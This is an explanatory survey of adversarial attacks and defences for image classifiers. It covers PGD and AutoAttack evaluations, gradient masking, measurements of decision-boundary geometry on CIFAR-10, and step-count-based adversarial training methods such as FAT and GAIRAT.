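The MNIST results in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" suggest some caution about drawing conclusions from five images. With a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the adversarially trained network classified 93.2% of digits correctly after one PGD run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 restarts. The strongest of these attacks therefore fooled the network on about 390 more of the 10,000 test digits than the weakest. A sample of five images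 would most likely contain none of these 390, however many times PGD ran on each.

Three years later, Croce and Hein attacked the same networks with a stronger set of methods. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture held up fairly well there. On MNIST, the most effective method was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the best gradient attack. This shows that resistance to gradient attacks can overstate resistance to attacks in general, though it doesn't contradict the conjecture, which is only about gradient attacks.

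The MNIST network's first layer may explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that training had left only 3 of its 32 filters in use, and that each ignored pixel values below a threshold. The derivative is zero for a pixel value just under the threshold, so a sign step doesn't change it, even if the budget would allow the attack to raise it past the threshold. A random start may push it past the threshold by chance, and a random search doesn't need the derivative.

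### Paths that stall far from the boundary

A network has masked gradients if its gradients are of little use to an attacker but it remains vulnerable to other attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished three causes: defences that include operations with no useful derivative, defences that add randomness when classifying, and defences that make gradients vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on such effects, and the researchers developed attacks to get around them.

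The simplest way to mask gradients is to multiply all the logits by a constant. Multiplying by 100 turns the earlier dog example's logits of 5, 3 and 1 into 500, 300 and 100. The highest logit stays the highest at every point in the input space, so the predicted labels and class boundaries don't change. But the probability of "cat" drops from 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient then becomes zero, as it may have done for BIM on Inception v3, and PGD stays at its starting point. Restarts don't help if the gradient is zero throughout the cube.

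Croce and Hein measured this effect in another 2020 paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. With a budget of 8/255, they tested a CIFAR-10 network that another group had proposed as a defence. It appeared to have a robust accuracy of 90.2% under PGD. After they divided its logits by a million, PGD reduced this to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with larger steps. The boundary was the same in all three tests. Their new method, FAB, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling. It uses the logits and their gradients to estimate where the boundary lies and then moves towards it.

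*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that one sign of masking is a gradient-free attack doing better than gradient attacks. By that test, even Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network looks slightly masked. But passing such tests proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to a widely used list of five signs of masking.

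### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and replaced both. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the cube, and adds momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the cube with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

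Their new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified image, it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in order. In the dog example it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. It reaches zero at the decision boundary.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size did. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. On the network with the huge logits, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with a targeted form of DLR.

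AutoAttack combines these two versions of APGD with FAB and Square Attack, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without adjusting it to any of them. For all but one network, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

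### The record in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust classifiers. AutoAttack can miss misclassified points too, so RobustBench also records results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence. One network on its CIFAR-10 list scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once researchers added attacked images made with a related network.

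In April 2026, the best confirmed accuracy on that list, for an L∞ budget of 8/255, was 73.71%. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.04%, and an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images scored 0.0%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review from October, still gives the same record, rounded to 74%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024.

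Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They still used adversarial training with PGD, taking ten steps of 2/255 from a random start. The main change since 2017 is the scale of training, which here used 300 million synthetic images. They predicted from a series of smaller training runs that accuracy would level off near 90% however large the network and dataset became. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

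They also showed people a small sample of the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated from the answers that human accuracy under the attack would also be about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. A classifier that changes its answer on those images is not clearly wrong.

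## The boundary around CIFAR-10 test images

PGD runs from different random starts end far apart, so a network that PGD can fool must have its boundary within reach in many directions. Paiton and colleagues measured directly in input space how far the boundary is from CIFAR-10 test images, how much it bends and which classes lie behind it.

### Searching for the closest directions

The method first looks for the shortest change that gives an image any wrong label. It then looks for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. Each search minimizes

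1/J(x + δ, y) + κ‖δ‖,

where J is the cross-entropy loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is a weight that the program tunes. The label must be wrong, the pixel values must stay in range, and δ must be at right angles to every earlier change.

The changes span a subspace, which contains every combination of them. The boundary could be close in the direction of each change but far away in directions that combine them, so Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each subspace and located the boundary along each by repeated halving. When they repeated the draw ten times for one image, the mean distance to the boundary varied by less than 1%.

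Clipping pixel values, as BIM does, changes a vector's direction, so directions that start at right angles may not stay that way. When Paiton and colleagues recreated the clipped directions used in two earlier studies, no pair was still at right angles. They avoided this by restricting their search to the allowed pixel range.

The researchers compared two copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. One was trained normally and had 95.25% accuracy on clean images. The other was adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.5 and had 90.83% accuracy. The researchers measured distances on 100 test images, ten per class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they stopped the search after it had found 50 directions.

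Fifty directions require a boundary that bends, so a linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, its boundary around an image consists of at most nine flat sheets, and a direction parallel to all nine never reaches any of them. Apart from effects of the pixel range, the search would find at most nine directions.

### How far away the boundary is

The table shows how many of the 100 images had the boundary within a given L2 distance, recalculated from the accuracies in the paper:

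| L2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

An L2 distance of 0.25, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by little more than 1/255. For 89 of the 100 images, the ordinary network's boundary was within this distance even in the tenth direction. The distance to the boundary grew slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with the largest increases in the first few. The changes needed to reach the boundary became visible at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

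The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly between the axes also. In a few subspaces, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along any of them, though this happened less often with adversarial training. These results exclude directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, that removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one.

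The larger WideResNet-70 gave similar results, and the type of training mattered much more than the architecture. Paiton and colleagues describe their MNIST results as largely consistent, but the close subspace is much smaller there. An ordinary MNIST network's boundary lay within a distance of 2 for about 98% of digits in the first direction and about 5% in the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions.

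A sign step of 1/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.22, about as long as the shortest distances in the table. Many different combinations of the 50 directions lead across an ordinary network's boundary after a similar distance, so an attack doesn't need to find the closest boundary point. This helps explain why PGD can succeed from so many random starts.

Random noise is still inefficient, because 50 dimensions are a small part of 3,072. A random direction has only about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace. If only that part helped move an image across the boundary, noise would have to be about eight times as large as a change entirely inside the subspace.

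### DeepFool steps straight to the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a way to find a nearby boundary point with much less computation. Unlike BIM, the method estimates where the boundary is, steps there and stops as soon as the label changes.

Let D_k be the logit of the original class minus that of class k, and let g_k be the gradient of D_k at the current point. If the network were linear, the distance to the boundary with class k would be

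|D_k| / ‖g_k‖₂.

DeepFool computes this for every other class, picks the smallest and moves by

−(D_k / ‖g_k‖₂²) · g_k.

It then recomputes the logits and gradients and repeats the step. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, it ends by multiplying the total change by 1.02 to push the image across.

For the earlier linear classifier with margin F = 3x₁ − x₂, one step from (0.5, 0.1) reaches (0.08, 0.24), the closest boundary point in straight-line distance. The L∞ version replaces the L2 norm with the L1 norm and the gradient with the signs of its components. It reaches (0.15, 0.45), the point where BIM crossed the boundary.

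The earlier example with one ReLU unit shows how DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the boundary. At (0, 0) the unit is off, the margin is 0.5 and its gradient is (−1, 0.5), so DeepFool moves to (0.4, −0.2). The unit switches on along the way and the margin drops to −0.55, so the attack has crossed the boundary and stops after a step of length 0.45. The closest boundary point is near (0.18, 0.03), at a distance of 0.18, so DeepFool's estimate is about 2.5 times the true distance.

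Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest change. It usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, its changes averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. That comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM used a single budget for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's changes were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's when measured by L∞ norm.

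In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) found larger errors by searching for closer boundary points. Their attack relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear within each of the many polyhedra that make up its input space, which makes it manageable to find the closest misclassified point inside one polyhedron. Because the boundary continues into neighbouring polyhedra, the attack samples points near the best solution so far, solves the same problem in each new polyhedron and keeps any improvement.

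On an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.5 appeared to be 93.2% when tested with DeepFool and 74.8% with PGD using 10,000 restarts. The new attack reduced accuracy to 25.8%. The errors were smaller on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool's estimates of robust accuracy were on average 8 percentage points above the best attack's, compared with 31 on MNIST.

Paiton and colleagues' distances are also upper bounds. If their search missed close points more often on the adversarially trained network, the table overstates the effect of that training, though the gap between the two networks is wide.

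### How the boundary bends

A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, and a straight line has curvature 0. The boundary in a 3,072-dimensional input space is a 3,071-dimensional surface that can bend by a different amount along each of 3,071 perpendicular directions. These amounts are its principal curvatures.

Paiton and colleagues computed the boundary's curvatures with the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the line perpendicular to a surface turns as a point moves along the surface. At the boundary between classes i and j, this line follows the gradient of f_i − f_j, so its turning depends on second derivatives. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces joined at sharp angles and has no second derivatives to measure, so they used networks with a smooth substitute for ReLU, which hardly affected accuracy. They tested their formula on spheres of radius r, where every curvature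 should be 1/r, and it was correct up to rounding error.

A positive curvature means the boundary curls around the image like the inside of a bowl, and a negative one means it bends away. At the closest boundary point, a positive curvature can't exceed one divided by the distance to the image. If the boundary curled more tightly than that, some other part of it would be closer to the image.

The curvature measurements covered 50 images, with ten directions for each. Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs. On the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative where the boundary was near an image, so the wrong class generally bulged towards the image. This fits the distance results, since a boundary that bulges separately along each axis would recede between the axes.

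Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to images. Curvature was much larger within the subspaces the search found than within random ones, and the two networks differed less in the random subspaces. A slice along random directions would therefore miss much of the curvature that an attack encounters. The larger network had similar curvatures, but that check covered only ten images, with eight directions for each.

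### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 directions from an image need not lead to the same wrong class. Paiton and colleagues summarized the mix by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to one class and highest if the directions are spread evenly over all nine. They averaged it over the ten images of each class:

| True class | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, adversarial training | WideResNet-70, ordinary training | WideResNet-70, adversarial training |
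|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |

Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50, all except bird and ship, but for only six on the larger network. Cat had one of the largest increases on ResNet-50 but a decrease on the larger network. Since each class's result is also based on only ten images, results for single classes are not reliable. The general increase is better supported, but it is modest on the larger network.

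Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the nearby classes less closely related in meaning to the true class. But the changes themselves often looked more meaningful. Some ships that the adversarially trained network labelled as cars had gained wheel-like shapes. One such ship, with a change of L2 size 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a slightly larger change of 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

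*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) argues from theory that an attacker can often choose among wrong classes because forcing a particular wrong label in a high-dimensional space requires only limited extra change.

### Why the boundary is so close

The CIFAR-10 measurements contradict the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated errors. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. A classifier with errors scattered this way could do well on every test set and still have an error next to every image. Szegedy and colleagues were right, however, that random sampling rarely finds adversarial examples.

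Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly. If so, a long enough step in any direction that partly follows the loss gradient will produce an adversarial example, and these examples fill broad regions. They moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and found that it stayed misclassified over wide ranges of ε, while the logits changed in a nearly piecewise-linear way.

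The CIFAR-10 measurements support the claim that the regions are broad, but near-linearity can't be the whole explanation. On a linear classifier, many perpendicular directions can succeed if they share the gradient between them. Fifty directions with equal shares would each have to be about seven times as long as the shortest change. But Paiton and colleagues' search takes the closest direction first, so on a linear classifier it would stop after at most nine directions.

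*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity more directly by finding every point along a line where a network's linear formula changes. A clean image and its FGSM copy lay in different linear pieces, and the formula changed more often in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because a line can pass through many pieces with almost the same slope. The number of changes shows that the network is not exactly linear, but it doesn't measure how far the logits depart from a straight line.

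In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) rejected both accounts. They pointed out that real images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Training data provide little information about how a classifier should respond to these low-variation directions, so the boundary can tilt along them and lie close to the images without causing many errors on the data.

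In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in a useful direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. But the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16 for an image one unit from the centre along the useful direction.

They also showed that a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples. They trained one on images whose left half was noise and whose right half was either black or white. It learned to ignore the noise, so its output could be changed only by switching the right half between black and white, which a person would also notice.

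Paiton and colleagues did not test the tilting account, though their distances are compatible with it. They list its connection with overfitting as future work. A proper test would compare the 50 directions with those in which CIFAR-10 images vary least. The original analysis of tilting also deals with a single flat boundary, so it would have to be extended to explain why the boundary is close in 50 perpendicular directions.

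The evidence is mixed on whether input dimension is another possible cause. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels per side, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, but fooling their linear classifier still took about the same change per pixel. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that attacks consistently become easier as dimension rises. Enlarging a digit adds pixels but almost no new information, which may explain the difference. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

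*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class. If that region extends in 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it fills nearly all the space, and almost any image lies close to it. In a simplified model that treats regions as ellipsoids, the expected distance from a random point to a region falls steadily as the region gains dimensions. This would explain why several wrong classes can be near the same image.

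### Attacks as tracers of steep directions

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) created directions in which the training data do not vary. They inserted rows and columns of constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images. In the main experiment, each 32-by-32 image became a 160-by-160 image in which only 4% of the pixels were original. Accuracy on clean images rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

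They then used BIM, PGD and related attacks to trace where the loss rises most steeply. When the attacks could change every pixel, original or inserted, by up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.00% under each one. Resetting the inserted pixels in the attacked images to their constant values raised accuracy to 88.11% for PGD and 60.02% for BIM.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the steep directions lie almost entirely among the inserted pixels. This fits the tilting account, in which a boundary can tilt freely along a direction with no variation. But 96% of the pixels were inserted, so an attack that changed every pixel equally would also have made most of its changes there. The attacks also didn't account for the later reset. An attack restricted to the original pixels might still succeed, as PGD did when it cut the accuracy of the network trained without inserted pixels to 0.07%. The recovered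 accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels.

The result also depended on the spacing. When the images were only twice as wide and high as the originals, clean accuracy still rose to 95.13%, but resetting the inserted pixels after PGD restored just 0.01%. The changes to the original pixels alone were enough to fool that network. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how the first layer's sampling lined up with the inserted pixels. Clean accuracy therefore rose even though the vulnerability was not confined to the inserted pixels.

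### What a flat slice can show

Paiton and colleagues also drew parts of the boundary as flat slices through input space. A slice consists of the points

x + a·u + b·v,

where x is the image, u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a and b are the coordinates on the page. The network classifies a grid of these points, and each label gets a colour. The straight-line distance between two points on the page is exactly their L2 distance in input space. Projections of hidden layers, by contrast, can distort distances.

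Each plane's horizontal axis is one of the 50 directions. Its vertical axis is the direction to the farthest sampled boundary point, minus the component along the horizontal axis, so the two axes are perpendicular. The plane shown for each image is the one where the boundary recedes most between the axes. The planes therefore show unusually irregular parts of the boundary, which is typically smoother.

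A two-dimensional slice shows only the boundary points in its plane, so the true distance to the boundary may be shorter than the distance measured in the slice. A connected region can also appear as two separate patches, as it would in a flat cut through both arms of a horseshoe.

Attack paths are also hard to draw accurately. A plane can always contain the clean image and two later points of a path, but the other steps usually lie outside it. When those steps are projected onto the plane, the colour beneath a point may differ from the label the network gives the actual image at that step. Bai and colleagues' plot of PGD paths shows the loss against the values of one original pixel and one inserted pixel. The attack also changes tens of thousands of other values, so the rising line does not show how much of the increase comes from those two pixels.

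## How many steps a crossing takes on Fashion-MNIST

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) took measurements at every step of 20-step PGD paths from 3,000 images on each of three small networks. The images come from the test set of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule used only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

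All three networks have two convolutional layers followed by one linear layer that turns 3,136 activations into ten logits. One network was trained only on clean images. The other two were trained adversarially, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale and equal weight on the losses for clean and attacked images. Even the smaller budget is about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

### Three measurements along a path

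Each path starts at one random point within the budget and uses a step size of α = 0.25ε. A pixel can therefore move from its clean value to the limit in four steps, or across the whole allowed range in eight. Durgule measured the cross-entropy loss at each step, the cosine similarity of successive gradients, and the first step that produced a wrong label.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, g and h:

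cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖₂ ‖h‖₂).

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. On a linear classifier with two classes, it is always 1. A high value doesn't guarantee that PGD keeps moving in one direction, because the steps use only the gradients' signs. In the earlier example with one ReLU unit, BIM's first two gradients point along (1, −0.5) and (3, 0.5), so their similarity is 0.81. But their signs are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two steps are at right angles.

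The count of steps to failure starts with the first gradient step, so it doesn't distinguish images that the gradient steps pushed across the boundary from images that the random start had already moved across. Durgule gives no separate figure for the latter. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the random start at ε = 0.1 moves an image by an L2 distance of about 1.6, while one step has a length of 0.7, so much of the change after one step is still noise.

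Robust accuracy comes from a separate and stronger test on all 10,000 test images, with three random starts for each.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

On the ordinary network, the loss rose quickly, and most paths had a wrong label after the first step. On the two adversarially trained networks, the loss rose slowly and levelled off before the twentieth step. With an attack budget of 0.1, the average final loss was 0.388 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.440 for the network trained at 0.2. Those losses correspond to true-class probabilities of 0.68 and 0.64.

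The two networks differed more in their gradients. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.758 (an angle of about 41°) for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 (about 79°) for the network trained at 0.2. The lower value then rose gradually along the path.

### A comparison across two budgets

Durgule's conclusion that average loss does not reliably distinguish strong networks from weak ones is based on a comparison across different attack strengths. The final losses differ by about 12.5% under attacks with ε = 0.1, while robust accuracy differs by nearly 60 percentage points under attacks with ε = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the two networks are about equally robust, with accuracies only 2.3 points apart, so one would expect their loss curves to be similar.

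A fair test needs the loss curves for ε = 0.2, which Durgule recorded but does not present. The accuracies suggest that these curves would differ between the networks trained at 0.1 and 0.2. When a network misclassifies an image, it assigns the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Among the clean images that each network classifies correctly, the attack at ε = 0.2 changes the label of about 90% for the network trained at 0.1 and about 19% for the network trained at 0.2. If the average loss uses each image's most successful run, it must be at least 0.63 for the first network and 0.13 for the second. A few very confident errors could still raise the second network's average, so these minimums don't prove that the curves differ.

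The number of steps to failure has the same problem. Durgule reports that this measure separates the networks most clearly, with scattered failures on the network trained at 0.1 and a large group of survivors on the network trained at 0.2. But these paths also use ε = 0.1, and at that budget about 85% and 89% of the initially correct images survive even three runs. Most images in both distributions should therefore never cross, with at most about 450 and 330 crossings among the 3,000 paths. The crossings may well come at different times, but the number of survivors can't differ much.

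The finding about gradient similarity holds up better, since the paths and the nearly equal accuracies share a budget. A network can evidently resist PGD equally well whether successive gradients mostly agree or are close to perpendicular. (Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so even 0.198 is far from random.)

On the network trained at 0.1, about 65% of test images withstand PGD at a budget of 0.1 but not at 0.2, so PGD finds their boundary at an L∞ distance between those two values. On the network trained at 0.2, this is true of only 7% of images. Paths inside the smaller cube show little of this difference. All of these results come from one dataset and one small architecture, and Durgule did not check the robust accuracies with AutoAttack.

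### Quick crossings and endless cycles

Fast crossings are common on larger networks too. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) counted steps on 12 robust networks for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used α = ε/4, but started from the clean image and allowed up to 1,000 steps. On every network, the median successful attack took two or three steps. Three steps move each pixel value at most three quarters of the way to its limit.

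An undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet also had a median of three steps. Adversarial training thus greatly reduces how many images cross, but those that still cross tend to do so almost as quickly. A few take far longer, so one CIFAR-100 network had an average of eight steps but a median of two.

Many failed attacks end in a cycle. PGD has no randomness after its starting point, so if a path returns exactly to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps forever. On eight of the 12 networks, the median failed run returned to an earlier point within 33 to 88 steps. On two CIFAR-100 networks, the median failed run used all 1,000 steps without repeating. According to Doldo and colleagues, the simplest cycle occurs when the path jumps back and forth between two points because the fixed step size overshoots the best point between them.

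In one such cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, the similarity between successive signed gradients settled near 0.7. Since every sign is 1 or −1, about 15% of the signs flipped at each step. So successive gradients can be similar even when the attack is making no progress. This may be relevant to the network trained at 0.2, whose gradient similarity rose along the path. Durgule suggests that the attack was settling on a dominant direction, but successive gradients would also become more alike if most pixel values had reached their limits and stopped moving.

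### Stopping soon after the crossing

Ordinary adversarial training keeps running PGD after an image has crossed, which usually carries it deeper into another class's region. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argued that this can harm training. In their two-class illustration, the attacked examples of each class lie among clean examples of the other class by steps six to ten. The network then has to learn one label for an attacked example and a different label for the clean examples around it. The researchers call this problem cross-over mixture.

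They looked for the same effect in the last hidden layer of an eight-layer network, using images from two CIFAR-10 classes. In a two-dimensional projection, the clean images' representations formed separate groups. The groups overlapped heavily after 20 PGD steps, and much less if PGD stopped as soon as the label changed. Stopping near the boundary would almost certainly reduce the overlap, so this comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't show that it harms training.

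Their remedy, friendly adversarial training (FAT), stops PGD either at the crossing or τ steps later, where τ is usually between 0 and 3. If the label never changes, PGD runs for its full number of steps. In the formal version, the attack finds the misclassified point with the lowest loss among those where the loss for the true class exceeds the loss for the predicted class by at least ρ. With cross-entropy, this difference is the margin with its sign reversed, so the condition requires a margin of −ρ or lower. The τ extra steps are a practical way of reaching that margin.

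Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as τ rose, but robust accuracy stopped improving at about τ = 2. Training with larger budgets gives better evidence that deep crossings are harmful. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 failed at budgets above about 0.06, whereas FAT with τ = 0 or 1 still worked.

In friendly adversarial training (FAT), the average number of steps PGD needed to cross a class boundary rose as training went on, with small jumps when Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. FAT therefore begins with short, weak attacks and moves to longer ones without a preset schedule. It also saves computation, since each step PGD skips would have required another gradient.

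On a large CIFAR-10 network, FAT reached 89.34% accuracy on clean images and 46.13% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network, with ordinary adversarial training, had reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, although 89% is still below what the same kind of network achieves with non-adversarial training.

### The number of steps as a distance

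In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) use crossing times to decide how much weight to give each training image. They observe that even large networks struggle to fit all their attacked training images, and argue that a network should concentrate on images near the boundary, since attacks change those labels most easily. Measuring the distance to the boundary directly would take too long, so they approximate it by κα, where κ is the number of PGD steps needed to change the label.

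If a path starts at the clean image and crosses on step κ, it has reached a misclassified point within an L∞ distance of κα, so the boundary is no farther away than that. On a linear classifier with two classes, κα is the exact distance rounded up to a whole number of steps. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.4 and α = 0.1, the boundary is 0.35 away and BIM crosses on the fourth step. With a random start, the boundary may be farther away than κα, because the path may begin close to the edge of the cube.

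The method, known as GAIRAT, multiplies each attacked image's loss by a weight such as

w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where K is the maximum number of steps and λ shifts the curve. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 in each batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weight before rescaling is 0.98 for an image that crosses on the third step, 0.5 for the fifth and 0.02 for the seventh. An image that never crosses has a weight of about 0.00005, so it hardly affects training at all. Images that are misclassified from the start have κ = 0 and the largest weight. Early in training, while the boundaries are still unreliable, all images count equally.

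On a large CIFAR-10 network, this weighting raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. The gain did not survive other attacks. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT fell below ordinary adversarial training once PGD multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the loss, and they attributed its apparent strength to gradient masking. Later the same year, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, compared several methods on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

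| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| FAT | 87.97% | 46.78% | 43.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| Weights based on probabilities (MAIL-AT) | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |

FAT holds up fairly well, gaining about three points of clean accuracy and losing one point under AutoAttack. GAIRAT scores six points higher than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but more than eleven points lower under AutoAttack. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks.

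### Where the step count goes wrong

Wang and colleagues blame the step count because it depends on the path the attack takes. One image kept its label through 50 steps of PGD, and the loss had almost stopped rising by step 14. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size changed the label at step 15. Judged by its step count under plain PGD, this image would have been classed as very safe. Similarly, in the earlier example with one input and a budget of 1, BIM moves away from the nearest boundary, which is only 0.7 away, and never crosses one.

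The other problem is that κ takes only a few values, eleven for a ten-step attack. Images at the maximum include both safe images and vulnerable ones that PGD failed to move across the boundary. The published GAIRAT algorithm also checks the label before each step but not after the last one, so an image that crosses on the tenth step gets the same count as one that never crosses.

Wang and colleagues replace κ with the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class, usually measured on the attacked image. This difference is continuous and does not depend on how many steps the attack took, though it still depends on where PGD ended. The change recovered nearly all the accuracy that GAIRAT lost under AutoAttack, but the resulting 44.22% was no better than the 44.90% from equal weights. They also changed the weighting formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate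 the effect of the distance measure. Adding the same weights to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.10% to 50.60%.

More recent work questions whether the most vulnerable images should get any extra weight. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Leaving out the hardest 10,000 images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robust accuracy fell to 49.71% when they left out the easiest 10,000 instead.

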